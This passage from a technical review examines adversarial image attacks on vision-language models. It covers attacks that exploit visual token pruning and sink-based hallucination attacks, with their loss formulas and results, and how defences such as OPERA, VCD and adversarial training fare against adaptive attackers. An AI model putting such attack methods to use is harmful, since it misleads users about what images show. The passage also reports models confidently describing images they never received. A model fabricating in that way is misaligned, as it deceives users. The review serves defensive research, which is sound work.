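Here s is a token's attention score and σ is the sigmoid. A pair with equal scores contributes 0.69, and the loss falls as the low-ranked token's score rises above the other's. A similar term reverses the order within the low-ranked group, so that the least useful tokens score highest. Two further losses align the keys of these tokens with the question's queries and push their vectors away from their clean values.

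As printed, the formula uses raw attention weights, which differ very little. For a bicycle token and a wall token from the example, the loss would be 0.6932 in one order and 0.6930 in the other. At this scale the loss is almost linear, so optimizing it mostly raises the average score of one group and lowers that of the other. The code may rescale the scores first.

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model, the question and the pruning method. The table shows percentage accuracy when FastV keeps 20% of the tokens. The perturbation budget was 32/255, much larger than in most attacks on VLMs. MME is a set of yes-or-no questions about perception and reasoning.

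| Model and test | Clean, all tokens | Clean, pruned | Attacked, all tokens | Attacked, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, POPE | 97.8 | 88.4 | 92.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, POPE | 95.5 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 88.2 | 74.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, TextVQA | 91.4 | 66.6 | 85.9 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA, MME | 87.1 | 83.6 | 80.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MME | 90.9 | 74.5 | 84.9 | 25.7 |

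Random noise lowered the pruned LLaVA's accuracy on POPE only to 79.1%. The attack also disturbs the ranking in a model that keeps all its tokens, but its later layers attend to the useful ones again, which is impossible once pruning has discarded them.

The ranking seems to matter more than the content of the promoted tokens. Without the loss that corrupts their content, the attack was just as effective on POPE but weaker on TextVQA, where it reduced accuracy by 62% of its clean value instead of 71%.

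Pruning doesn't make every attack stronger. An ordinary attack aimed at the full model cut Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on MME to 20.5%, but accuracy rose to 32.7% with FastV turned on. This attack wasn't designed to survive pruning, and some of its effect was probably lost with the deleted tokens.

The transfer version, T-CAA, works without the target's weights or pruning settings. Different models rank different patches lowest, so the attacker adds a border around the photo, meant to be a region that all the models treat as unimportant. The attacker uses a surrogate model to optimise one pattern that raises attention to the border and another that lowers attention to the photo, targeting layers 1 to 11. The border makes up about 30% of the patches.

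T-CAA cut accuracy on pruned models by 25% to 67% of its clean value, depending on the models and settings. When the target models kept all their tokens, they retained 81% to 89% of their accuracy. The attack's budget is 16/255 for the photo but 255/255 for the border, so the border's pixels can take any value. The team argues that the border could pass for a natural margin, but it is visible, and a service that recognised it could crop it off.

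### Attacking the tokens likely to survive

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has the visual encoder's weights but doesn't know the pruning method or how many tokens it keeps. Ordinary encoder attacks direct part of their perturbation at tokens that pruning will delete. The paper's attack, CAGE, concentrates on tokens that are likely to be kept.

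For each token i, CAGE estimates the probability πᵢ that the number of tokens kept, K, is large enough to include it. It treats every K from 16 to 192 as equally likely. The top 16 tokens always survive, so they have a probability of 1. A token with 100 others ranked above it survives if K is at least 101, which is true of 92 of the 177 possible values, so πᵢ is 0.52. The attack then maximises the weighted average distortion:

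L = Σ πᵢ dᵢ / Σ πᵢ

where dᵢ is one minus the cosine similarity between the token's clean and attacked vectors. A second, lightly weighted term raises the attention of the most distorted tokens so that they survive. CAGE therefore wants the model to keep the corrupted evidence, whereas CAA wants it to throw the useful evidence away.

The table gives LLaVA's accuracy in per cent, averaged over five pruning methods, with an attack budget of only 2/255. VEAttack is an ordinary encoder attack, and VQA-v2 is a large set of general questions about photos.

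| Tokens kept | VQA-v2: clean | VEAttack | CAGE | TextVQA: clean | VEAttack | CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 (no pruning) | 74.5 | 55.8 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 34.7 | 26.5 |
| 192 | 73.4 | 55.4 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 33.5 | 23.4 |
| 64 | 69.8 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 31.1 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 61.6 | 50.3 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 25.5 | 15.7 |
| 0 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 |

CAGE is clearly stronger than VEAttack, but most of its damage occurs even without pruning. On VQA-v2, it lowers the unpruned model's accuracy by 25 points. Pruning from 576 tokens to 64 lowers accuracy by another 4.4 points under attack, about the same as the 4.7 points on clean photos. Pruning adds more to the damage on TextVQA, where it lowers accuracy by 7.6 points under attack and 4.1 on clean photos. Answers there often depend on a few patches containing text, and when those are corrupted, the model has little other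 useful information.

### Errors that appear only when pruning is on

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of pruning by counting an error only if the model answered wrongly on the attacked photo with pruning, but correctly on that photo with all tokens and on the clean photo both with and without pruning. Someone who tests the model only with all tokens and then deploys it with pruning would miss every such error.

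They then tested the effect of token choice separately from token content. They took VEAttack images that had caused this kind of error in LLaVA with VisionZip and swapped a few kept patches for discarded ones, leaving every vector unchanged. With 64 tokens, swapping four of the 54 kept patches corrected 38.5% of the errors, compared with 18.4% for four random swaps. The choice of tokens therefore affects the answer even when their content is fixed. However, the team used the correct answer to choose the swaps, so the test helps diagnose the errors but can't be used as a defence.

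The CIRA attack needs only the encoder's weights. It maximises the correlation between the attacked attention scores and the reverse of the clean ranking. It also penalises changes to the vectors of useful tokens that fall below the cutoff, so that a model with all its tokens can still use them. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, 20.4% of eligible answers across three datasets and four pruning methods became wrong only under pruning. The rate rose from 12.0% with 192 tokens kept to 28.8% with 32. When the model kept all its tokens, the attack made 6.9% of correct answers wrong.

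CAGE caused pruning-only errors in 5.9% of cases, but it also made 50.2% of answers wrong when the model kept all its tokens. Those answers can't count as pruning-only errors, so the lower figure doesn't mean CAGE is less harmful. CAA caused pruning-only errors in only 3.2% of cases. Li and colleagues tested it with an eighth of its original budget, and three of their four pruning methods rank tokens in the encoder, while CAA targets attention in the language model.

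In the same month, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, presented a similar attack called FATA. Several people worked on both papers, so the two aren't fully independent evidence. FATA takes the 64 patches with the most attention in the clean image, lowers that attention and keeps the direction of their vectors close to the original:

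L = Σ sᵢ + (1 − average cosine similarity to the clean vectors)

The table shows average accuracy in per cent over four sets of questions. The team adapted the attack to the two newer models.

| Model | Tokens kept | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | All 576 | 93.2 | 89.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64 | 83.0 | 73.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16 | 57.6 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | All | 89.6 | 88.9 |
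| Qwen3.5-9B | One third | 80.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1/9 or 1/18 | 65.1 | 48.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | All | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | One third | 86.0 | 75.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1/9 or 1/18 | 66.4 | 52.5 |

So the weakness is not limited to old models. But the LLaVA tests don't reproduce ordinary pruning exactly. After choosing the surviving tokens, the team filled all 576 positions with copies of them, which kept the language model's input at its original length.

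An ablation also suggests that much of the effect doesn't depend on lowering attention. On LLaVA, FATA made 22.1% of eligible answers wrong under pruning. A version without the attention term, which starts from random noise and is optimized only to preserve the vectors, still made 14.5% wrong. Pruned models seem fragile under almost any small change, and FATA raises the error rate by about eight more points.

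### Declining, answering wrongly or inventing

A user who gets no answer knows that something is missing, but a false "no" about an object in the image or an invented detail can mislead the user about what the image shows. The accuracy figures don't separate these outcomes. The CAGE evaluation, for example, counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer, so a refusal and a confident falsehood both scored zero.

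LLaVA still got 44.3% of the VQA-v2 questions right without any image tokens, which suggests that it often guesses. It did slightly worse with 16 tokens corrupted by CAGE than with none. Qwen2.5-VL got only 17.0% right without image tokens, perhaps because it declined more often or guessed less well.

The published examples show wrong and invented answers. In CAGE's illustration, the attacked model says a dog is on a bed when it is on a sidewalk. In CAA's, a driving assistant answers "Yes" when the safe answer is no, because pruning has removed the relevant part of the scene.

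On POPE, a model that misses the object would probably answer "no", and always answering "no" scores 50% on the standard questions. CIRA lowered LLaVA's score to 50.3% with one pruning method and 32 tokens, which fits, although random guessing would give the same score. Qwen2.5-VL's 6.1% under CAA is far below chance, which would make sense if most of that sample's questions were about objects in the photo, or if the model often gave neither a "yes" nor a "no".

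All four teams tested short answers, so their accuracy figures don't measure how much a pruned model would invent when describing an image freely. In a free description, the model could omit an object whose tokens were discarded or replace it with something plausible.

### Pruning rules that resist attack

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, argue that pruning can itself be a defence. Their rule deletes image tokens whose vectors lie far from those of language, because they think such tokens make a model unpredictable. They report fewer hallucinations as a result. An attack on attention scores may not work against this rule, since it uses distance instead of attention, but an attacker who knew the rule could target the distance.

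Keeping dissimilar tokens, as DivPrune does, also helps. Under CAGE, with 64 tokens kept, LLaVA scored 48.3% on VQA-v2 with DivPrune and 43.0% with VisionZip. On clean images, DivPrune was slightly more accurate on VQA-v2 but almost five points less accurate on TextVQA. CAGE uses attention to predict which tokens will be kept, so this comparison favours DivPrune, and an attack designed against DivPrune might be more effective.

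Other rules still use attention scores but make the selection harder to manipulate. The CAGE team tried penalising tokens whose scores change under random noise, and choosing the tokens to keep at random from a larger pool. Li and colleagues instead rank the tokens in four copies of the image, shifted by up to seven pixels (half a patch), and keep those with the best average rank. Tokens promoted by CIRA usually rank highly in only one copy. The table shows accuracy in per cent for LLaVA with VisionZip and 64 tokens.

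| Rule | Test and attack | Clean: before → after | Attacked: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise unstable scores | VQA-v2, CAGE | 69.3 → 68.3 | 43.0 → 48.4 |
| Draw from a larger pool | VQA-v2, CAGE | 69.3 → 69.1 | 43.0 → 46.6 |
| Average over shifted copies | POPE, CIRA | 79.6 → 78.4 | 64.6 → 78.3 |
| Average over shifted copies | TextVQA, CIRA | 49.5 → 49.4 | 32.2 → 49.0 |

The CAGE paper states that favouring stable or random tokens substantially lowers clean accuracy, but in these results the loss never exceeded 1.5 points, even with other token counts. The bigger problem is that both rules recover only a small part of the performance lost to the attack.

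Averaging over shifted copies reduces pruning-only errors from 18.2% to 3.4% under standard CIRA, but the encoder has to process four images instead of one, which uses up some of the computation that pruning saves. Averaging also works much less well when the attacker knows about it. When Li and colleagues optimised CIRA over the same four copies, averaging reduced pruning-only errors only from 17.0% to 12.7%.

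Deleting suspicious regions reduces accuracy on clean photos much more. In the CAA paper's tests, removing the regions that the attacked model ranked highest raised the pruned model's accuracy under attack from 33.7% to 66.9%. It also lowered accuracy on clean photos, where those regions usually contain the evidence for the answer, from 84.1% to 65.5%.

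## Defences and how they hold up under attack

Most defences against false descriptions target ordinary hallucinations, where nobody has altered the image. They change how the model chooses words, where its attention goes or how it is trained. Wang and colleagues ran their sink attack against five of these defences, and the share of hallucinated sentences rose under all five. Other defences deal with altered images, using an encoder trained on attacks or a step that cleans the image first.

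### Changing how the model chooses words

OPERA, the 2023 method based on the observation that hallucinations often follow response sinks, modifies beam search. For each partial caption, it takes the five most likely next tokens and checks whether the recent words all attend to one earlier word. To do this, Huang and colleagues use their stripe score, the product of the weights a token receives from later ones, but first multiply every weight by 50. A token with three weights of 0.1 scores 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and one with three weights of 0.01 scores 0.125. The highest score, φ, becomes a penalty:

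P(next token) = softmax(score − αφ)

OPERA makes candidate words less likely if they continue a strong stripe in the attention map. Because stripes show up late, it can also remove words it has already generated. If the same token has had the highest score at 15 or more recent steps, the decoder goes back to that token and chooses a different next word.

On 500 COCO photos, 50.4% of Shikra's captions contained a hallucinated object with beam search, compared with 36.2% with OPERA. For LLaVA-1.5, the share fell from 48.8% to 44.6%. But it was 45.0% with greedy search, so OPERA did little more for LLaVA-1.5 than undo a disadvantage of beam search. On POPE, OPERA improved LLaVA-1.5's score by only half a point. Huang and colleagues point out that POPE's short answers leave little room for response sinks.

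VCD (Visual Contrastive Decoding), from *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), targets words that come from language habits. It runs the model on the photo and on a distorted copy, then combines the scores for each possible next token:

score = (1 + α) × score on the photo − α × score on the distorted copy

Suppose the photo shows a green banana, and the model gives "yellow" a score of 3.0 and "green" 2.8. On the distorted copy, which hides the colour, the scores are 2.5 and 0.5. With α = 1, "yellow" gets 2 × 3.0 − 2.5 = 3.5 and "green" gets 2 × 2.8 − 0.5 = 5.1, so the model writes "green".

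On a set of POPE questions about objects that often appear together, VCD raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.1% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 75.5% to 80.0% in Qwen-VL. The reported precision and recall imply that, with VCD, LLaVA-1.5 recognised more of the objects that were present but also wrongly answered "yes" for 37% of the absent ones, up from 29%. In InstructBLIP, that error rate fell from 43% to 36%. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* later found almost no difference between VCD and ordinary beam search on LLaVA-1.5.

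### Moving attention to the image

Kang and colleagues introduced Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR) in 2025, along with their test for image sinks. VAR changes the attention weights directly. It skips heads that give the image less than 20% of their attention. For the hallucination tests, it then selects heads in which at least half of the attention on the image falls on non-sink tokens. In these heads, VAR moves 60% of the attention on all sinks, including text sinks, to the non-sink image tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

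For example, a head might give 0.5 of its attention to a text sink, 0.1 to image sinks, 0.3 to other image tokens and 0.1 to other text. VAR moves 0.36 from the sinks to the other image tokens, which raises their total to 0.66 and multiplies each of their weights by 2.2. If the head was attending mostly to the wrong patch, that patch gains the most.

VAR raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE from 84.8% to 85.9% and lowered its share of captions with a hallucinated object from 45.0% to 43.2%. The method must redistribute attention only in selected heads, because redistributing it in every head left the model unable to produce answers, with scores of zero on all three benchmarks tested.

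Tang and colleagues report much larger gains with VisFlow, which boosts attention to selected image tokens and weakens heads that focus on the system prompt or the preceding text. On POPE's hardest questions, VisFlow raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 73.5 to 84.4, while VAR raised it only to 73.6. The team multiplied the attention on image sinks by 20 for POPE, because they think these tokens hold a summary of the scene, but by 0.4 for captions. Since opposite treatments worked on different benchmarks, a higher score on one benchmark can't show that attention on sinks is generally wasted or useful.

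In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested redistribution on two newer models, using V*, the benchmark of small details in large photos. They moved attention from the image sinks to the other image tokens while the model read the prompt. This raised attention to the object each question was about by a factor of up to 2.6 in Qwen3-VL-8B, and doubled or tripled it in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy stayed the same in both models, although 3% to 11% of the answers changed.

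This edit shows that a model can attend much more to the right object without answering better. Unlike VAR, it left the text sink's attention alone, so it doesn't refute VAR's results on older models. Another approach in the same paper helped more. When the model became uncertain, the team gave it an enlarged crop of the region with the most attention, first removing the sinks from the attention map if the model didn't rely on them. Accuracy rose in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.3 points on average. Unlike moving attention, the crop can restore detail that the model lost when it shrank the photo.

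None of these attention edits was tested on adversarial images in the paper that introduced it. Redistribution might help an attacker, because it makes the answer depend more on image tokens that the perturbation has corrupted. Attention Hijacking raises the image's weight relative to the question's for the same reason.

### Training the model or its encoder

Three of the defences tested against the sink attack use additional training. "Less is more", a 2024 method unrelated to the pruning paper with a similar title, trains a VLM to end its answer before adding details that aren't based on the image. LRV-Instruction teaches the model to recognise incorrect instructions by including examples of them in its training data. LURE leaves the original VLM unchanged and trains a second one to find and rewrite hallucinated objects in the original's answers. None of these methods trains on adversarial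 images.

Adversarial training does. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Schlarmann and colleagues that applies it to the visual encoder alone. The training process repeatedly looks for the small perturbation that most changes the encoder's output, then adjusts the encoder's weights to undo the change:

minimise over f: max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the encoder being trained and f₀ is a frozen copy of the original. The loss is small only if f's output stays close to f₀'s output for the clean photo, even under the worst perturbation within the budget. Developers can then put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the language model. A 2025 approach that Li and colleagues also cite includes adversarial images in both pre-training and instruction tuning.

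An adversarially trained encoder is a promising defence against the sink attack, because the attack's images transfer best between models with similar encoders. If the perturbation works mainly by corrupting the image tokens, making those tokens more stable should reduce the errors. But the training covers only perturbations within a chosen limit. It doesn't cover a printed patch with no limit on its pixel values, or a perturbation of 16/255 if training stopped at 4/255. The encoder may also lose detail, because learning to ignore small differences between images can make it miss ones that matter, such as one letter on a sign.

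Wang and colleagues tested the sink attack only on models with standard encoders. A useful experiment would run it on the same VLM with a standard encoder and then with a robust one, measuring both response sinks and false statements. If the robust encoder prevented the false statements but strong sinks still formed, corrupted image tokens would be a more likely cause of those statements than the sinks.

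### Cleaning the image first

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the VLM processes the image. A common method adds random noise and then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to restore a natural-looking picture. Wang and colleagues suggested this defence for future work but did not test it.

Adding noise may not be enough to stop an attack, even if the noise is larger than the perturbation. One of LLaVA's patches has 588 colour values. Suppose an attack changes each by 8 steps, in a pattern of increases and decreases that one of the encoder's features responds to. If the feature sums the changes in the direction of the pattern, the total is 588 × 8 = 4,704. Random noise with a standard deviation of 25 steps mostly cancels out in the same sum, typically contributing about √588 × 25 = 606. The perturbation therefore contributes almost eight times as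 much as the noise, even though the noise is about three times as large at each value. This means the defence also relies heavily on the diffusion model, which pulls the picture towards typical photos that don't contain the pattern.

The defender has to add enough noise to remove the perturbation, but too much also removes real details, which the diffusion model then has to fill in. It might turn a blurred label into a readable but wrong one, which the VLM would then describe accurately. Simpler processing removes less detail but also gives less protection. JPEG compression, for example, weakened Attention Hijacking but didn't stop it.

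### The sink attack on defended models

Wang and colleagues ran the five published defences with their default settings. The table shows the percentage of sentences that GPT-4 judged to be hallucinated.

| Model | Defence | Clean | 2/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | OPERA | 50.27 | 53.50 | 52.33 | 55.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VCD | 51.38 | 54.46 | 57.69 | 62.42 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Less is more | 43.74 | 46.22 | 47.68 | 52.77 |
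| MiniGPT-4 | OPERA | 43.71 | 57.09 | 60.78 | 59.03 |
| MiniGPT-4 | LRV-Instruction | 67.19 | 69.73 | 70.75 | 71.43 |
| MiniGPT-4 | LURE | 48.57 | 58.21 | 59.42 | 59.97 |

The rate rose in all 18 comparisons. At the largest budget, the average rise was 9.4 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for the same two models without a defence. These tests had no random-noise control, and the three budgets again shared one clean baseline.

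Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack broke every defence and brought hallucination back to its undefended level. For LLaVA-1.5 on clean photos, that level varied with the decoding rule, from about 45% with greedy search to 48% with nucleus sampling and 60% with beam search.

The claim fails for OPERA on LLaVA-1.5. OPERA uses beam search, so the fair comparison is plain beam search's 59.62%, and OPERA's rate under attack never rose above 55.86%. The attack still added errors, but OPERA's advantage over plain beam search barely changed, from 9.4 points on clean photos to 9.2 points at the largest attack budget. Greedy search without any defence did better than OPERA on both clean and attacked photos.

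On MiniGPT-4, the attack cancelled most of OPERA's benefit. Its advantage over beam search shrank from 14.4 points on clean photos to 0.2 at the middle budget and 5.6 at the largest. The same is true of VCD and LURE, whose rates at the largest budget exceeded the undefended clean rate under every decoding rule. The result for "Less is more" is unclear because the paper doesn't give the decoding rule for this test. Its highest rate, 52.77%, is above the undefended clean rates for greedy search and nucleus sampling but below the one for beam search.

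LRV-Instruction was a weak defence even before any attack, because MiniGPT-4 hallucinated more on clean photos with it than without it. Wang and colleagues highlight that 75.54% of words were hallucinated under attack with LRV-Instruction, more than in the undefended model, but the figure was already 70.82% before the attack.

### Stopping before a sink

Wang and colleagues' defence, early stopping, ends an answer before a response sink appears. On clean photos, it shortened answers by 45% on average. They report that quality fell by 64%, but the scores in their paper fell by about 31% on average, from 8.58 to 5.55 for InstructBLIP and from 8.81 to 6.39 for MiniGPT-4.

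The attack still worked when early stopping shortened the answers. At the largest budget, it raised the share of hallucinated words by 17 points in InstructBLIP and 6 points in MiniGPT-4. Without early stopping, it raised InstructBLIP's share by at most 1.1 points, from 77.3% to 78.4%.

The attack probably seemed so weak on InstructBLIP's full answers because the text after the stopping point was already almost entirely hallucinated. On clean photos, an average of roughly 54 of the 56 words after that point were hallucinated, compared with about 24 of the 47 before it. The attack's effect therefore showed up mainly in the earlier part. Early stopping cut more than half of the description, which brought InstructBLIP's hallucination under attack below the undefended model's level on clean photos.

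### Attackers who know the defence

Defences against ordinary hallucinations rely on patterns that usually accompany them, but an optimised image can cause the same errors without those patterns. OPERA, for instance, rolls back the output only after a stripe has formed in the attention map, and no further than the start of that stripe. In the breakfast example, "woman" came before the attention sink, so rolling back to the sink would not have removed it.

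VCD is based on the assumption that distorting a photo removes visual evidence. On an adversarial image, the distortion may instead weaken the perturbation and restore some of the correct evidence. Suppose the attacked photo gives the wrong word, "woman", a score of 3.0 and the right word, "man", 2.8, while the distorted copy gives them 1.0 and 2.0. With α = 1, VCD changes the scores to 5.0 for "woman" and 3.6 for "man", so the wrong word's lead grows from 0.2 to 1.4. This could help explain why VCD had the largest rise of the three defences on LLaVA-1.5, but Wang and colleagues don't report the scores needed to check.

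A defence can also look strong because the attack was not designed for it. An adaptive attack includes the defence in the optimisation. Against OPERA, the attacker could add φ to the loss, so that the image produces false words without a strong stripe. Against VAR, they could compute the gradient with the redistributed weights. A purifier that adds random noise is harder to optimise against, but the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

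Wang and colleagues call OPERA and early stopping adaptive because these defences respond to sinks. They don't describe an attack optimised against any of the defences, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage. OPERA's result on LLaVA-1.5 therefore doesn't show that OPERA would withstand an attack designed to defeat it. The tests of VAR and VisFlow used only ordinary images.

Among the attention-based defences discussed here, only Li and colleagues' pruning rule, which averages token rankings over four shifted copies of the image, has been tested against an adaptive attack. The rule lost most of its effect, and in some settings it did not help. On MME with 192 tokens kept, the adaptive attack caused pruning-only errors in 3.6% of cases without the defence and 5.0% with it.

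## Checking whether an answer rests on the image

Even with a good defence, users have to decide whether to trust a particular answer. Anyone with a chat window can check whether the answer depends on the image by repeating the question without it, with part of it covered, or with an enlarged crop. Other checks need token probabilities, and a few need the model's weights.

### Asking without the image

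*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested what leading models do when the image is missing. The Stanford team wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "Identify the bird species in this photograph", and sent them with no image and no hint that one was missing. The team used GPT-5 to judge whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. A reply that did neither counted as a "mirage", the team's term for a confident description of an image that doesn't exist.

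All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Teaching notes from the University of Virginia list rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. When the team added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The judge didn't check whether a reply described anything, so an evasive reply could count as a mirage.

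The models invented specific details about images they had not been given. Asked about a tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asked about a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro counted 98 people. When the team told Gemini that an image was attached and asked for diagnoses, it reported diseases more often than normal findings. Attacked models also write fluent falsehoods, but they do receive an image. Fluent, detailed text is therefore no evidence that a model has used an image, even when there is no attacker.

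The rates come from the companies' APIs. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' chat products, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt brought the rates back to levels similar to those from the APIs.

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard benchmarks. Four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with images for three of the benchmarks. The figures without images are calculated from the team's counts of correct answers.

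| Benchmark | Answer options | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 5 | 43.8 → 61.5 | 44.9 → 63.5 | 32.1 → 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 5 | 43.9 → 65.5 | 49.2 → 65.9 | 37.9 → 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 4 | 47.9 → 76.0 | 49.6 → 68.0 | 44.6 → 81.0 |

The team states that every model's score without images was higher than the number of points it gained with them. Gemini 3 Pro's counts don't fit this claim on the first two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts may come from a different run, since mentioning the benchmark's name in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores.

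The share of accuracy that a model keeps without images includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing at random. But all the scores in the table are well above chance, so the questions' text must contain useful clues. The team trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading VLMs tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

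To compare models more fairly, the team deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter also removes lucky guesses (three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate 49% of the questions) and keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, so the low score doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 can't read microscope images.

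An auditor should remove the image without telling the model. Telling the model that the image is missing and asking it to guess is a common control, but it can underestimate how much the model gets from the text. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks under this control than when the image was removed without notice.

If a model gives the same answer with and without the photo, it may not have needed the photo. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label suspect answers, but treats the label only as a proxy. A model that looked at a photo of a ripe banana would say "yellow", and it would say the same without the photo. The comparison would not flag the answer about the attacked breakfast photo, because the photo's pixels did change that answer.

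### Newer models and wrong images

Other tests confirm that models often answer without an image. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the older o3 model answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time in OpenAI's own test. *MMGist* (2026) gave only the text of benchmark questions to five models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Their accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro.

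A model can also receive the wrong image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. Without the right image, ten open models, some trained more than once, still answered as if they had it in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases. Training them to decline in such cases lowered the range to 2.9% to 18.1%. But one model, trained four times, also declined 3.5% to 25.0% of questions with the right image.

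Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. Removing the image wouldn't reveal this problem, because the model may be reading the wrong X-ray correctly. Across ten subject areas, having the image raised commercial models' accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, so an unchanged answer is much more suspicious in some areas than in others.

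*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses a separate CLIP encoder to check whether the question and image match. If they don't, the system withholds the answer. Mirage rates in 14 VLMs ranged from 57.3% to 75.0%, and the detector cut the rate to 7.5%. It probably wouldn't stop the breakfast attack, because the altered photo still matches a question about breakfast.

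The evidence on the newest models is less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to "hallucinate inputs". That category includes inputs other than images, so the result can't be compared with the Stanford rates.

### Covering or replacing part of the photo

Covering part of a photo with a grey box tests whether an answer depends on that region. The auditor should also cover an equal area elsewhere, because an unfamiliar box can itself change the answer. Covering the pixels is better than deleting image tokens, because the remaining tokens may still contain information about the object.

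Changing the object gives a more precise test. If a model says that a banana is yellow, the auditor can recolour it green and ask again. An answer of "green" would show that the model responds to the colour in that region. If the model still answers "yellow", that would suggest it relies on the usual colour of bananas, though the edit might also look unnatural or be too small for the encoder to register.

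On an attacked photo, either edit may also disrupt the perturbation, so a changed answer might mean that the edit broke the attack rather than that the model relied on the object. If a harmless edit elsewhere in the photo changes the model's answer about an obvious fact, that is a reason to suspect an attack. A stable answer doesn't rule one out, because an attack can survive such edits. Attention Hijacking, for example, often survived cropping.

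### Asking again with a crop

Asking a model to look again gives it no new visual information. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues in which a model didn't re-examine the image just because it wrote a phrase like "look again" in its reasoning. The re-look method from Zhang and colleagues instead uses the key edit to remove the sinks from the attention map, then adds an enlarged crop of the area with the most attention.

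The crop covers a third of the image's width and height. While the model reasons, the method tracks the entropy of the next token. After at least 32 tokens, the first time the entropy exceeds 1 nat (about the uncertainty of a choice between three equally likely tokens), the method inserts the crop as a second image. For Gemma 4, the method skips the edit and reads the map from layers with few sinks.

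The gain averaged 4.3 percentage points across the four benchmarks, with 5.0 on the three fine-detail benchmarks and 2.1 on the one with more varied questions. Cleaning the map made the crops more accurate. In Qwen3-VL-8B, crops from the raw map missed the relevant object 78% of the time, compared with 10% for crops from the cleaned map.

The raw map still raised that model's accuracy on V* by 2.1 points, compared with 3.7 for the cleaned one. V* has only 191 questions, so these gains are about four and seven more correct answers. Over all 28 comparisons between the two maps, the average gain was 2.9 points with the raw map and 4.1 with the cleaned one.

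Zhang and colleagues designed the method to improve answers on ordinary photos, not to detect or resist attacks. A crop of an attacked photo would contain the same altered pixels, although enlarging them might weaken the perturbation. An adversarial patch that captures attention could also end up in the crop. The method triggers a second look only when the model is uncertain, so a confidently wrong answer might never trigger one.

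An auditor can instead choose the crop by hand and ask about it in a new conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree because the model made the same mistake twice.

Attention maps are a poor guide to whether an answer is true. *HaloProbe* showed this for average attention, and *Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a further problem with how concentrated a map is. The second paper used Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps from gradients, on 500 correct and 500 hallucinated answers from LLaVA-1.5. Compared with those for correct answers, the maps for hallucinated answers had 5.1% higher entropy (they were more spread out) when the object was present, but 6.2% lower entropy when it was absent. An auditor would therefore need to know whether the object is in the image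 before using entropy to judge an answer.

### Detecting errors from uncertainty

A detector can also look for signs that the model is unsure. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty. Conflict is high when the model has strong evidence both for and against the same output. Ignorance is high when it has little evidence to rule out alternatives.

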